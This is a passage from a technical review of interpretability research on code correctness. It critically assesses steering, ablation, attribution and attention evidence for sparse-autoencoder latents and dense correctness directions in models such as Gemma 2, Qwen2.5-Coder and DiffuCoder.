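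Basu and colleagues also found a case where the targeted direction did better than a random control. In a second model, they added the average difference between activations on caught and missed cases. At a strength of 1, this corrected five cases and spoiled five, while a random direction corrected seven and spoiled seven. At a strength of 5, the targeted direction had a net gain of ten cases and the random one a net loss of six, so testing only one strength could have shown an advantage or none, depending on the strength chosen.

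Better controls for Gemma would be layer 16 latents that are active about as often as 11225 but have separation scores near zero. With 19 such controls, an irrelevant latent would have a one in twenty chance of repairing the most programs, which matches the usual significance threshold without assuming a baseline. Running that many controls is feasible on a model of this size. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) plots the success rates of 32 runs with randomly selected latents on the same model, though for a different task.

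Random directions are a useful addition to an irrelevant latent, which still represents something and may have its own effects. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) tested one unrelated latent at the same coefficient and random unit vectors at the same layer, with five vectors over a range of coefficients and 50 at the main one. It also measured how much each intervention changed the residual stream's length and direction. The stream was nearly twice as long on prompt tokens as on generated tokens (about 1,577 against 840), so a coefficient of 1,000 disturbed it proportionally much more during generation than on the prompt.

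Even steering vectors of equal length can differ in their effects. In *Look Before You Steer*, some latents needed much larger coefficients than others to produce the same change in behaviour, and a latent's similarity to its neighbours partly predicted how large a coefficient it needed. One remedy is to adjust each control's coefficient until it changes the text of as many programs as the correct-steering latent does, whether or not the changes affect test results, and then compare how many programs each repairs.

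This kind of matching guards against controls that damage the model too much. When Cho and colleagues reran their method with shuffled labels, the model scored 6.24% on MMLU. Randomly chosen latents gave 6.29%, and the properly selected ones gave 55.48%. Guessing among four options would give 25%, so the control scores are well below chance, although the paper describes them as close to it. The control latents must have stopped the model from answering properly, and nearly any latent that didn't do so would have looked good in comparison. Still, the label shuffling suggested earlier for the latent search would also suit the steering runs, provided the coefficient search is also rerun on the shuffled data. Tahimic and Cheng tuned their coefficient of 29 for the latent they hoped would work, so a control without its own tuning would be at a disadvantage.

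With only 11 repairs, even a good control may be inconclusive. Suppose a control repaired three failing programs, none of them among the 11. An exact McNemar test, which uses only the problems on which the two interventions disagree, would give $p\approx0.06$. The difference would reach the 5% level only if the control repaired two or fewer, so a larger set of problems would be at least as valuable as more controls.

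### What a correction rate of 4% can mean

At temperature zero, the model takes the most probable token even if another is almost as probable. Suppose Gemma's first line for `char_frequency` was only slightly more probable than a line that begins a loop. A push in almost any direction might reverse that order. The model then continues the program from the new first line, and sometimes the new program works.

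A disturbance of this sort could produce both of the reported rates. Let $h$ be the share of programs it replaces with substantially different ones, $r_f$ the chance that a replacement passes when the original failed, and $r_p$ the chance that it passes when the original passed. Then

$$c = h\,r_f, \qquad b = h\,(1-r_p).$$

With $h=0.4$, $r_f=0.10$ and $r_p=0.63$, the correction rate is 4.0% and the corruption rate 14.8%. These three values are invented but plausible. The problems the model has failed are mostly hard for it, so a fresh attempt seldom succeeds. It passed some of the other problems only narrowly, so a fresh attempt at those can fail. A direction unrelated to correctness would then break working programs at a higher rate than it repaired failing ones, as happened here.

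Of the three quantities, $h$ can be measured by comparing the text of the steered and unsteered programs, and the other two can be estimated by sampling the unsteered model twenty times on each problem at a moderate temperature. If the repairs fall on problems that the unsteered model sometimes solves, and occur about as often as the formula predicts, chance would be enough to explain them, without supposing that the latent pushes towards correct code. Repairs on problems that the unsteered model never solves in twenty attempts would be hard to explain by chance.

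Despite the corruption rate, latent 11225 could still push Gemma towards correct code. The latent is active more often on problems that Gemma passes, and Tahimic and Cheng steer with the same coefficient, 29, whether or not it is already active. Where it is already strongly active, the sum may exceed anything the later layers normally receive. The effect of such an overshoot can be abrupt. When Cho and colleagues steered this model's chat version towards refusing harmful requests, refusals rose from 46% to 60% at their standard strength but fell to 7.5% at twice that strength. If overshooting also breaks Gemma's programs, using a smaller coefficient, or steering only where the latent is off, should preserve most of the repairs and spare most of the working code. If steering merely disturbs the model, these changes would reduce the repairs along with the damage.

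Steering may also have a real effect on something other than correctness. A direction that makes the model more likely to write a full function, instead of a one-line shortcut or a comment, would repair some programs and break others that were correct. Cho and colleagues had a similar worry that their gains on MMLU might have come from better formatted answers. They removed the 11 of their 25 latents that related to punctuation, code syntax and similar features, and the remaining 14 kept 89% of the improvement. A single latent can't be divided this way, but there are only 11 repaired programs, so someone could compare each with the original and note whether the first attempt used the wrong method, made a slip in the right method, or had no proper function.

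## Removing latents and tracing what changes inside the model

Steering can put a model into states that no prompt would produce, so a steering effect doesn't show that the model uses the direction on ordinary inputs. Removing the direction tests this more directly. If a model writes a working program but fails on the same prompt with the direction removed, the original computation depended on that direction.

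Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, distinguish activations that are sufficient to restore a behaviour from those that are necessary to maintain it, and note that neither property implies the other. Adding a latent direction gives evidence of sufficiency, and removing it gives evidence of necessity. Removing a direction also removes every signal it carries, so if it marks both good code and the start of an indented line, the damage may come from losing either signal.

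### Deleting the steering directions from Gemma 2

Tahimic and Cheng removed directions by weight orthogonalization, which stops every layer from writing along the chosen direction. They did this separately for the two steering latents and for their control latent from layer 1, then ran the test problems again. Their percentages correspond to these counts:

| Direction removed | Passing programs that broke | Failing programs that began to pass |
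|---|---|---|
| Correct-steering (layer 16) | 83.6% (97 of 116) | not reported |
| Incorrect-steering (layer 25) | not reported | 2.2% (6 of 272) |
| Control (layer 1) | 19.0% (22 of 116) | 5.5% (15 of 272) |

The difference between 97 and 22 broken programs is far too large to be due to chance. Tahimic and Cheng conclude that the correct-steering direction is necessary for generating code.

Orthogonalization avoids the mismatched coefficients that made this control hard to interpret in the steering experiments. But deleting a direction changes the model more if the residual stream usually has a large component along it, and Tahimic and Cheng do not report the size of that component for either latent. A direction from layer 1 may also represent something the model uses only in early layers. Deleting almost any direction in active use at layer 16 might do more harm than deleting such a direction,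 so one control from layer 1 can't show that the layer 16 latent is unusual for its layer.

Tahimic and Cheng expected that removing the incorrect-steering direction would reduce errors, but it repaired fewer programs than removing the control did. They take this as further evidence that selecting by separation score had not produced a useful latent for incorrect code. They are probably right, since this latent mainly promotes the number eight. But the test was also hard to pass, because most failing programs probably fail for lack of a method that Gemma doesn't have. Removing a direction can't supply that method, so it can repair only programs that the direction had caused to fail.

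Breaking a program is much easier, since almost any serious damage to the model will do it. The 83.6% figure therefore shows only that the model needed the direction for something. Finding out what it was needed for requires examining the outputs.

### Correct code or any code

Removing the correct-steering direction turned working programs into comments or empty strings. Because the comments were relevant to the task, Tahimic and Cheng infer that the model could still identify the task but could no longer write executable code. This describes a general loss of the ability to write code. A model that had lost only the ability to distinguish correct code from incorrect code should still write functions, but with errors such as a wrong condition or a missing case.

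According to Tahimic and Cheng, the direction promotes formatting tokens such as spaces, tabs and comments. Every prompt ends with the comment `# Solution:`, so to write a program the model has to finish that line, begin a function and indent its body. If the direction helps with this step, a model without it might well keep writing comments or stop. This account doesn't fit the list of tokens perfectly, because removing a direction that promotes comments should, if anything, reduce them. The direction may also act through later layers, or the edit may have caused the damage in a different layer.

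Several simple tests would help decide between the two readings. One is to count how many outputs contain a function with the required name and compute the pass rate among those alone. Checking whether the output is valid Python would not be enough, because an empty file or a file of comments is also valid. Of the 116 programs that originally passed, 19 still did after the edit. If none of the other 97 outputs contained the required function, every such function the edited model wrote for these problems was correct, which would suggest that the direction matters for starting a program rather than for getting it right.

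Another test is to include each function's opening line in the prompt, such as `def char_frequency(string):`. If the edited model then completed most functions correctly, the edit would have mainly removed its ability to start them.

Correctness can also be measured without having the model generate code. An experimenter could make a faulty copy of each MBPP reference solution by changing one operator, such as `<` to `<=`, and confirm that the copy fails the tests. The original Gemma presumably assigns the reference a higher probability than the faulty copy in most cases. If the edited model did so just as often, the direction would not be needed to tell correct code from incorrect code, even if the model's own code were much worse.

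Other tasks, such as copying a function from the prompt, continuing an English paragraph, or answering simple arithmetic questions, would show how general the damage is. If the edited model cannot copy working code, its failure on MBPP is weak evidence about correctness. The most useful controls would be layer 16 latents that also promote spaces, tabs and comments but activate equally often on passing and failing problems. Several are needed, preferably with components in the residual stream about as large as that of the correct-steering direction. If deleting them also produced empty outputs, formatting would be the likely explanation.

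Ferrando and colleagues found a more specific pattern with their latent for unknown names. They asked the chat version of Gemma 2 2B 100 questions about things it did not know. Adding the latent's direction raised refusals to almost 100%, and orthogonalizing the weights against it greatly reduced them. As a comparison for steering, they also added ten random latents at the same layer and coefficient. They counted refusals by searching for stock phrases, so a model producing gibberish would also appear to refuse less, and the removal result holds only if the edited model otherwise answered normally. Still, the two interventions moved refusals in opposite directions, whereas in Tahimic and Cheng's experiments, adding the correct-steering direction and deleting it both left Gemma with fewer working programs.

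### Attention to the test cases

Tahimic and Cheng also checked whether steering changed the model's attention. An attention head gives each earlier token a weight, and the weights add up to 1. For the last token of the prompt, they summed these weights across all heads in the steered layer for each of three parts of the prompt: the problem description, the test cases and the closing comment. They then compared each part's share of the total with and without steering.

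Steering towards correct code raised the share of attention on the test cases by 14.60 percentage points, while steering towards incorrect code lowered it by 12.69. Steering towards incorrect code also raised the closing comment's share by 17.54 points. The description's share fell by less than 8 points in both conditions. Tahimic and Cheng conclude that successful code generation depends on attending to test cases rather than descriptions, and they recommend prompts that favour test examples over elaborate descriptions.

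These shifts were produced by the steering, however, and almost any vector would produce some shift. A head computes a score for each earlier token $j$ from a query $\mathbf{q}$, which depends on the current token, and a key $\mathbf{k}_j$, which depends on token $j$. Leaving aside normalization and the change in the keys, adding $\alpha\mathbf{d}$ to the stream changes the score to

$$s_j' = \mathbf{q}\cdot\mathbf{k}_j + \alpha\,(\mathbf{W}_Q\mathbf{d})\cdot\mathbf{k}_j,$$

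where $\mathbf{W}_Q$ is the matrix that computes queries. The second term differs between tokens because their keys differ, so the push moves attention towards some tokens and away from others whether or not $\mathbf{d}$ has anything to do with correctness. The change need not be large. If a head divided its attention equally between the test cases and everything else, adding 0.6 to the score of every test token would raise their share from 50% to about 64.6%. Tahimic and Cheng report no attention shifts for their control latent, so it is unclear whether an irrelevant direction would do the same.

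The steering results also count against the paper's conclusion that attending to test cases makes programs succeed. Correct steering increased attention to the tests on average, so the number of working programs should have risen, but steering broke 17 programs and repaired only 11. Comparing these two groups would be more informative. If attention to the tests rose on the repaired problems but not on the broken ones, that would support the conclusion, though the evidence would be weak with so few problems.

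The Gemma Scope SAE for layer 16 reads the residual stream after that layer, so a vector added there cannot change how the last prompt token attends within layer 16. Since the attention did change, Tahimic and Cheng presumably added the vector before the layer's attention heads, slightly earlier than where the SAE had found the direction. For the incorrect-steering latent, that would leave one layer between the added vector and the output instead of none.

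One could easily test the advice about prompts without looking inside the model, by running the unsteered Gemma once without the description and once without the tests and comparing the pass rates. The prompt without tests would have to state the function's name and arguments, because in this template only the tests give them. The description of the minimum-cost path problem, for example, never says that the function must be called `min_cost`, and a correct program under any other name fails all three tests. The tests therefore matter a great deal for a reason unrelated to how the model reasons about the problem, and some of the attention they receive may go to the name.

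### Attribution on unaltered code

An experimenter can also estimate what a latent contributes without changing the run. Templeton and colleagues did this for an addition latent in Claude 3 Sonnet (1M/697189), which is active on the names of functions that add numbers. It is active on `bar` when `bar` adds its arguments but not when `bar` multiplies them. It is also active on `bar` when `bar` only calls another function, `foo`, that performs the addition. The latent therefore responds to what the function does, even when the definition contains no plus sign.

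Clamping this latent on code that did not involve addition made the model behave as though it had been asked to add. This is the same kind of evidence as the invented traceback. But on ordinary code that calls an addition function, the latent was also among the ten with the strongest attributions for the model's answer.

The attribution of a latent estimates how much a chosen output would lose if someone switched the latent off. It uses the difference between the model's scores for two possible next tokens, such as the right answer $a$ and an alternative $b$:

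$$A_i = f_i(\mathbf{x})\;\mathbf{d}_i\cdot\nabla_{\mathbf{x}}\,(z_a - z_b).$$

The gradient $\nabla_{\mathbf{x}}$ gives how fast this difference changes as the stream moves in each direction. In the earlier toy example, the latent has activation 2 and direction $(0.6,0.8)$. If the gradient is $(0.5,1)$, moving one unit along the latent's direction raises the difference by $0.6\times0.5+0.8\times1=1.1$, so the attribution is $2\times1.1=2.2$. Switching the latent off should therefore reduce answer $a$'s lead over $b$ by about 2.2.

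The estimate is exact only if the later layers respond linearly. Templeton and colleagues checked it on two prompts, one about someone's feelings and one about a basketball player's state, by clamping each active latent to zero, one at a time. Attributions had a correlation of about 0.81 with the measured effects, while activations had a correlation of only 0.12. For example, a latent for the Los Angeles Lakers had one of the five largest effects in the basketball prompt but ranked only 70th by activation. Neither prompt involved code, so the accuracy of the estimate for the addition latent is less certain. That latent's place in the top ten also doesn't show how large its effect is.

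Still, attribution connects the addition latent to an answer that the model gave without interference. *Scaling Monosemanticity* reports no such analysis for the code error latent. The closest evidence is that the latent is strongly active at `rihgt`, but the correlation of 0.12 suggests that strong activation poorly predicts influence on the next token. The missing analysis would be simple to run by computing each latent's attribution for the start of a traceback versus `3` on the unaltered session with the misspelled variable, then ablating the highest-ranked latents to confirm the result.

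In *CodeCircuit*, He, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used a related method on programs written by the chat version of Gemma 2 2B. For each line of code, they built an attribution graph, which traces how latents contribute to one another and to the output. Their latents come from transcoders, which resemble SAEs but are trained to reproduce what one part of a layer computes. In a binary search, the model wrote `high = mid` instead of `high = mid - 1`, an error that can make the loop run forever. They traced the line to one latent in the middle layers, which they interpret as a "greedy matching" heuristic. When they set the latent to zero, the model wrote `high = mid - 1` and finished a correct function.

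This is stronger evidence than the Gemma orthogonalization that a latent caused a particular bug, because removing the latent repaired one line and left working code around it. But it is one chosen case, presented without a success rate or a control. The two versions differ only in whether `- 1` follows `mid`, and if the model gave them nearly equal probability, zeroing any of many other latents might have had the same effect. A different form of binary search would be a good test. If the loop runs while `low < high` and `high` starts at `len(nums)`, then `high = mid` is correct and subtracting 1 can give a wrong position. If zeroing the latent made the model subtract 1 there too, the latent would be affecting whether the model writes `- 1` regardless of whether it is correct, and removing it would introduce a bug.

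### Several latents for one error

If the model still printed a `NameError` with the code error latent switched off, related latents might be supplying the same information, which can hide the latent's causal role. For example, suppose two latents, $a$ and $b$, both reach an activation of 2 on the misspelled variable. A later layer adds the two activations, caps the sum at 2, and raises the score for a traceback by three times the result, or $3\min(a+b,\,2)$.

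| Code and intervention | $a$ | $b$ | Change in traceback score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty, no intervention | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| Faulty, $a$ set to zero | 0 | 2 | 6 |
| Faulty, both set to zero | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sound, no intervention | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sound, $a$ clamped to 3 times its maximum | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Faulty, $a$ clamped to −5 times its maximum | −10 | 2 | −24 |

Removing either latent alone changes nothing, although together they produce the whole effect. Attribution would also miss them, because the sum is 4, well above the cap, so a small change in either activation has no effect and the gradient along both directions is zero. Steering with $a$ still gives both results that Templeton and colleagues obtained, a traceback for sound code and no traceback for faulty code. Those results are therefore compatible with a code error latent whose removal would not change the model's output on that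 prompt.

Heimersheim and Nanda describe this arrangement as an OR gate, in which either component is enough, whereas an AND gate needs both. If a traceback required two latents at once, removing either would prevent it, but raising only one on correct code would not produce it.

Other components may also respond to a removal by doing more than usual. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) found that knocking out one attention layer caused another to increase its effect, which partly made up for the loss. Heimersheim and Nanda put the compensation at about 70%, so the removal still has a smaller but usually visible effect. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found similar compensation for single attention heads, though it was imperfect and varied between heads. It is less clear whether latents behave the same way, and *The Hydra Effect* leaves the question open.

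*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) summarizes earlier work that attributes some of the compensation to normalization. Suppose a vector has two perpendicular parts with lengths 3 and 4, so its total length is 5. Scaling the vector to length 1 reduces the parts to 0.6 and 0.8. If an experimenter removes the longer part before scaling, the shorter part ends up with length 1 instead of 0.6, even though its length before scaling is still 3. One latent is usually a small part of the residual stream, so removing only one should have a modest effect of this kind.

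Tahimic and Cheng saw a large effect when they deleted the correct-steering direction in Gemma, so nothing else in the model took over its function, whatever that is. The 2.2% repair rate is more ambiguous because latents can be redundant, and others could have kept the same programs failing.

Removing latents in groups would help with the code error latent. An experimenter could zero it together with the latents whose directions are most similar to its own, and compare the result with removing random, equally large groups of active latents. Attribution alone is not enough to choose the group, since it can be zero for latents that compensate for each other. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* mentions a more selective procedure, which removes the main components first and then looks for others whose removal now has a larger effect. In the toy example, removing $b$ changes nothing while $a$ is present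 but lowers the traceback score by 6 once $a$ is gone.

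## Steering code correctness without a sparse autoencoder

A model may spread information about an error over several latents, in which case steering with one of them uses only part of the signal. A dense direction can use all of it. Experimenters compute it from activations on working and faulty programs, without an SAE, and add it to the residual stream as they would a latent direction. If dense directions repair more programs than latents do, the SAE isn't helping with steering, though it may still be useful for other purposes.

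### The difference of means

The most common dense direction is the average activation on passing programs minus the average on failing ones:

$$\mathbf{v} = \frac{1}{N^{\text{pass}}}\sum_{\text{pass}}\mathbf{x} \;-\; \frac{1}{N^{\text{fail}}}\sum_{\text{fail}}\mathbf{x}.$$

Suppose two working programs both have the activation $(2,0)$, while two faulty programs with different bugs have $(1,2)$ and $(1,-2)$. The averages are $(2,0)$ and $(1,0)$, so $\mathbf{v}=(1,0)$. As a probe, $\mathbf{v}$ scores each program by the dot product $\mathbf{x}\cdot\mathbf{v}$. The working programs score 2 and the faulty ones score 1, so the probe separates them perfectly.

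An SAE splits the same vector into parts. Writing each activation as the SAE's reconstruction plus its error term gives

$$\mathbf{v} = \sum_i \left(\bar f_i^{\,\text{pass}} - \bar f_i^{\,\text{fail}}\right)\mathbf{d}_i + \left(\bar{\mathbf{e}}^{\,\text{pass}} - \bar{\mathbf{e}}^{\,\text{fail}}\right),$$

where the bars denote averages. (The decoder's bias is the same for both groups and cancels.) Steering with one latent keeps a single term of this sum. The dense direction keeps every latent whose average differs between the groups, as well as the part of the difference that the SAE cannot reconstruct.

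The drawback is that an experimenter can't see what the direction contains. If passing programs also tend to be shorter, steering with $\mathbf{v}$ pushes towards short programs too. With an SAE, an experimenter can list the terms and drop those that concern irrelevant features such as punctuation. An SAE also learns its directions from unlabelled text, but this matters less here because Tahimic and Cheng needed labelled programs anyway to choose their latents. A dense direction avoids their large search, and so avoids much of the risk of selecting a latent that scored well by chance.

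### Gains on Qwen2.5-Coder

The most favourable evidence comes from *Interpreting Code Correctness in Language Models through Activation Steering* (ICML 2026). The paper tests the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder models with 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters on MBPP+, a version of MBPP with many more tests per problem. Adding the correctness direction raised pass@1 by up to 15.6% for the smaller model and 11.0% for the larger one. Subtracting it lowered pass@1 by up to 12.9% and 11.7%. The paper concludes that correctness lies along a single axis in the residual stream, and that this axis has a causal role.

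Positive and negative steering have opposite effects, which is the strongest part of this evidence, as it was for the code error latent in Claude 3 Sonnet.

The abstract leaves the size of the gain unclear. It does not specify whether the percentages are relative. If the unsteered model solved 60% of the problems, a relative gain of 15.6% would bring it to about 69%, and a gain of 15.6 percentage points to about 76%. The abstract also describes adding the direction as a way to recover failing programs and subtracting it as a way to break working ones, so the direction may have been added only on problems the model had failed. In that case, pass@1 could not fall. On Gemma, counting only repairs would have turned a loss of 1.6 points into a gain of 2.8.

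"Up to" suggests that the figures come from the best of several settings. Choosing the best setting on the test problems inflates the result, but probably not by enough to explain the reported gains. Suppose an experimenter tries 50 independent combinations of layer and strength on 400 problems, and each combination changes 40 outcomes, for better or worse with equal probability. The best combination would typically show a gain of about 3.6 points, well below 15.6 points and also below the roughly 9 points that a 15.6% relative gain would mean at a 60% baseline.

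A larger worry is that the direction may improve something other than correctness. *Steering Code LLMs with Activation Directions for Language and Library Control* (2026) reports that difference-of-means directions could often change which programming language or library a code model used, sometimes against the prompt's instructions, so averaged activations evidently pick up coding style easily. Suppose an instruction-tuned model sometimes fails because it surrounds its code with text that the test software can't handle. A direction computed from passes and failures would then partly represent output format, and steering with it would raise pass@1 without improving any algorithm.

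Directions chosen for another purpose can also raise pass@1 a little. *A Mixture of Linear Corrections Generates* (2025) reports that steering Qwen2.5-Coder-7B towards more secure code improved its security ratio by 8.9% and its pass@1 on HumanEval by 2.1%. The gain on MBPP+ is much larger, but this HumanEval result is a reason to compare it with the effect of other meaningful directions as well as with no steering.

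### Readable but not repairable in DiffuCoder

Miglani, Chadha and colleagues (2026) found nearly the opposite in *A Heckler in the Hidden State*. They studied diffusion language models, which start with masked positions and fill them in over several steps instead of writing from left to right. An error might therefore appear in the activations while the model can still change the program.

They computed difference-of-means directions for six such models, averaging the residual stream over the tokens of each program. They compared only attempts at the same problem, so a direction that tracked only the problem's difficulty would have an AUROC of 0.5. This makes it a much better test than reading Gemma's latents at the end of the prompt. The best layers reached AUROCs of about 0.68 to 0.82, depending on the model.

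A further check used programs that differ by one small edit, such as `<` changed to `<=`. Some edited programs still passed their tests and others failed. The comparison matched these two groups by type of edit, so the presence of `<=` alone could not distinguish them. The activations of one model, DiffuCoder-7B, separated the groups with an AUROC of 0.670 on 392 edited MBPP+ programs and 0.692 on 334 from HumanEval+. These scores are modest, but they suggest that the direction reflects more than general style.

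The probe added little information beyond the model's own output probabilities. For DiffuCoder, the probe scored 0.842 and a simple confidence measure (how concentrated the token probabilities are) scored 0.838, though on only 19 problems. For Qwen2.5-Coder, which Miglani and colleagues included for comparison, the probe scored 0.677 and the log probability of the whole program scored 0.703. These results are hard to reconcile with the claim in *Interpreting Code Correctness in Language Models through Activation Steering* that token probabilities are largely disconnected from whether code works.

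Steering DiffuCoder did not help. Its pass@1 was 0.433 without steering and 0.429 on average with ten random directions of the same length. A push towards passing lowered it to 0.388, and a push towards failing to 0.298. A second experiment on 30 problems also counted the programs that compiled:

| Direction applied to DiffuCoder | Programs that pass | Programs that compile |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15 | 26 |
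| Correctness direction, added | 14 | 24 |
| Correctness direction, subtracted | 5 | 16 |
| Random direction, added | 15 | 22 |
| Random direction, subtracted | 14 | 24 |
| Learned direction, added | 5 | 9 |
| Learned direction, subtracted | 15 | 27 |

The learned direction was a vector trained to make reference solutions more probable. Training used only eight solutions and a fully masked program, and the resulting vector was almost perpendicular to the correctness direction. Adding it mostly produced code that would not compile, so raising the probability of correct solutions in training evidently did not guarantee better programs.

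Subtracting the correctness direction did far more damage than any random direction did, so the size of the intervention alone can't explain the effect. Ten fewer programs compiled, so some of the damage was to syntax. But if syntax errors had affected working and faulty programs equally, about nine of the 16 programs that still compiled should have passed, and only five did. Subtracting the direction may also have produced some programs that compiled but behaved wrongly, although 30 problems are too few to be sure.

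Random vectors are a fairly weak control for this purpose. In a space of thousands of dimensions, most random vectors point in directions along which ordinary activations hardly vary, so adding them may have little effect on later layers. A difference between averages of real activations is more likely to point in a direction along which they do vary. Shuffling the pass and fail labels before computing the difference would give a control with this property. If steering with the shuffled directions did as much damage, the drop from 0.433 to 0.298 would have little to do with correctness.

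### One verdict for many kinds of error

Miglani and colleagues suggest that a general pass-or-fail label may be too coarse for repairing a program. One failing program needs a different boundary condition, another a missing update, and a third a new algorithm. Averaging over them leaves only what they have in common.

In the toy example, adding $\mathbf{v}$ to the faulty activation $(1,2)$ gives $(2,2)$, which the probe scores as a working program. But adding $\mathbf{v}$ doesn't change the second coordinate, which distinguishes the two bugs, in either $(1,2)$ or $(1,-2)$. No single vector could correct that coordinate for both bugs, because they need opposite changes.

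A small project page, *Vanilla Steering for LLM Arithmetic*, illustrates this with five-digit addition. A probe in layer 4 separated right from wrong sums perfectly, but steering along its direction changed at most 9.8% of the answers. Steering along the last layer's output weights for the correct digit changed 100%. The second method works like the last-layer latent that made Gemma write eights, and it requires the experimenter to know the answer in advance. It doesn't repair the model's arithmetic, but it shows how much difference knowing the correct digit makes to steering.

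If this explanation is right, steering should work better when many programs need the same correction. Yan and Yao (2026), in *Interpreting and Steering for Safe and Correct Code Generation*, found something close to this for security flaws. In Llama-3.1-8B, a direction computed from safe and vulnerable code cut the rate of unsafe deserialization from 64.7% to 19.6%. The usual fix for that flaw replaces one dangerous function with a safe one. For path traversal, where more than half of the training pairs had no clear type of fix, the rate fell only from 32.9% to 27.1%. The pattern is only suggestive, because they studied just five flaws and one didn't fit it well.

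Steering can sometimes help without specifying the answer. Lucchetti and Guha (2025), in *Understanding How CodeLLMs (Mis)Predict Types with Activation Steering*, used it to correct wrong predictions of variable types in five models. Programs need different types, so a fixed direction can't contain the right one for each. They argue that the models already have a mechanism for predicting types, which often fails to activate on unfamiliar programs, and that steering activates it. A correctness direction in Qwen2.5-Coder could similarly make the model use an ability it already has. It would then fix only the errors that the model already has the ability to avoid.

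The ICML paper reports that separating passing from failing code is not enough to predict successful steering, and that the axis must also be geometrically coherent. This presumably means that the differences between correct and incorrect programs must point in similar directions. In the toy example, the probe is perfect, but the differences point in dissimilar directions. They are $(1,-2)$ for one bug and $(1,2)$ for the other, with a cosine of −0.6.

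The other explanation is that later layers change or cancel the push. Miglani and colleagues say that both explanations fit the asymmetry between the two directions. Cancellation seems to me to fit less well, because the push towards failing clearly had an effect, so later layers would have to cancel only the push towards success. They might do so if they respond to signs of failure but not to extra signs of success.

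An experimenter could distinguish the two explanations by computing a separate correctness direction for each later layer and scoring the steered activations there. If the score soon returned to its unsteered value, the later layers would have cancelled the effect of steering. If the score stayed high and the program still failed, the model would be representing a faulty program as correct, as the first explanation predicts.

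### What could reconcile the two results

In a diffusion model, the push acts at every step on the whole unfinished program, while Qwen2.5-Coder fixes each token before writing the next. If the push leads Qwen2.5-Coder to choose a better method early, that choice could improve the rest of the program. The probe predicted correctness better on DiffuCoder than on Qwen2.5-Coder, so probe quality doesn't explain the difference in steering results.

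The push may also have been too strong. In their experiment on 30 problems, Miglani and colleagues used a push of 0.4 times the residual stream's norm. DiffuCoder tolerated random pushes of that size, but the activations for passing and failing programs may differ by much less, as those for frightening and neutral scenes did in *FearCaut-Qwen*. Overshooting could explain why pushing in either direction did harm, and a push a tenth as large might have helped slightly.

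Weaker steering has worked outside programming. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) fitted a correctness direction on 200 questions and tested it on another 617. The steering strength was at most a quarter of the average norm. In Qwen2-7B the effect was 9.1 percentage points, compared with −0.8 for a random direction and −0.3 for a perpendicular one. The advantage was at least 4 points in all six models tested. Correctness directions can therefore have specific effects on answers to questions, but these results don't show whether they do so for whole programs.

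The choice of component may also matter. Yan and Yao ranked attention heads by how well a probe could read safety from them, and again by how much switching each one off changed the model's preference for safe code. The two rankings were practically unrelated. Steering heads from the top of the first ranking mostly had less effect than steering heads from the top of the second. An experimenter who picks the layer where a probe works best could easily miss the one where steering would help.

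Finally, 30 problems are too few to rule out a gain of the size reported for Qwen, since 11 percentage points would be only about three programs. If steering repaired five programs and broke two, a McNemar test would give $p\approx0.45$. The earlier sweep points towards a loss, but pass counts in that sweep differed even between repeated unsteered runs, so its small differences deserve little weight. The evidence for the large loss from the negative push is much stronger than the evidence for the small loss from the positive push.

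A failed steering experiment is also more convincing if the same implementation can steer another behaviour. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) likewise found that correctness could be decoded but that fixed steering did not correct answers, and it included a refusal-steering test to check that the implementation worked. Steering DiffuCoder towards a different coding style with the same implementation would provide a similar check.

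Yan and Yao provide some independent support for the Qwen result. They added a safety direction at some attention heads of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct and a correctness direction at others. They derived the correctness direction by comparing safe programs that worked with safe programs that didn't. The share of correct programs rose for four of the five security flaws. On path traversal, for example, it rose from 72.9% to 78.6%, whereas the safety direction alone lowered it to 71.4%. But they chose the strengths and heads using the evaluation questions, and another language model judged the correctness of most programs.

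### Hardware code and corrections that depend on the program

One way around the limits of a fixed vector is to let the push depend on the current activation. Akyash, Mashnoor and colleagues (2026), in *CASS-RTL*, did this for register-transfer level code, which describes digital circuits. They looked for attention heads whose attention changed more between a correct and an incorrect design than between two correct designs written differently. The subtraction is meant to remove differences of style. They combined the outputs of the selected heads into one long vector $\mathbf{X}$ and steered it with

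$$\mathbf{X}' = \mathbf{X} + \alpha\,\mathbf{B}\mathbf{B}^{\top}\left(\boldsymbol{\mu}^{+}-\mathbf{X}\right),$$

where $\boldsymbol{\mu}^{+}$ is the average over correct designs and the columns of $\mathbf{B}$ span a small set of directions. With $\alpha=0.3$, each step moves the activation 30% of the way to the correct average along those directions. An activation already at the average doesn't move, which avoids the overshoot that a constant push can cause.

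On the VerilogEval benchmark, the share of designs that worked on the first attempt rose from 37.1% to 48.7% for a 14-billion-parameter Qwen coding model and from 18.2% to 28.8% for CodeLlama 7B. Fixed difference-of-means steering at selected heads reached 44.8% for the Qwen model and 24.3% for CodeLlama. On the harder CVDP benchmark, the reported percentages are consistent with a set of 78 designs, so the gains amount to five designs for the Qwen model and one for CodeLlama.

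This method probably does not steer along a correctness direction. Akyash and colleagues subtracted each group's average from its activations, then used principal component analysis to find the directions of greatest variation, which form $\mathbf{B}$. The subtraction removes the average difference between correct and incorrect designs. In the toy example, the centred activations are $(0,0)$ twice, $(0,2)$ and $(0,-2)$, so the main direction is $(0,1)$, which is perpendicular to $\mathbf{v}$. Steering then moves $(1,2)$ to $(1,1.4)$ and $(1,-2)$ to $(1,-1.4)$.

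Each bug gets its own correction, as the coarse-verdict explanation would require. But steering towards the average of the *incorrect* designs, $(1,0)$, would have the same effect, because the two averages differ only along $\mathbf{v}$. The gains may therefore come only from making unusual activations more typical. Real activations would not separate this cleanly. Repeating the experiment with the incorrect average as the target would show how much the difference between correct and incorrect designs matters.

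Switching off the selected heads reduced the number of working designs far more than switching off random ones, so the model needs the selected heads to write circuits. As with the deletion of Gemma's correct-steering direction, though, what it needs them for may be less specific than correctness. The number of heads, 30, was also the value that worked best on VerilogEval itself.

*Manifold-Guided Attention Steering* similarly corrects an attention head only when its output is farther than a learned threshold from the region typical of correct solutions. It reports better results than fixed steering on benchmarks including HumanEval and MBPP. Together with the hardware results, this makes corrections that depend on the program look more promising than fixed steering.

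### Reading correctness without steering

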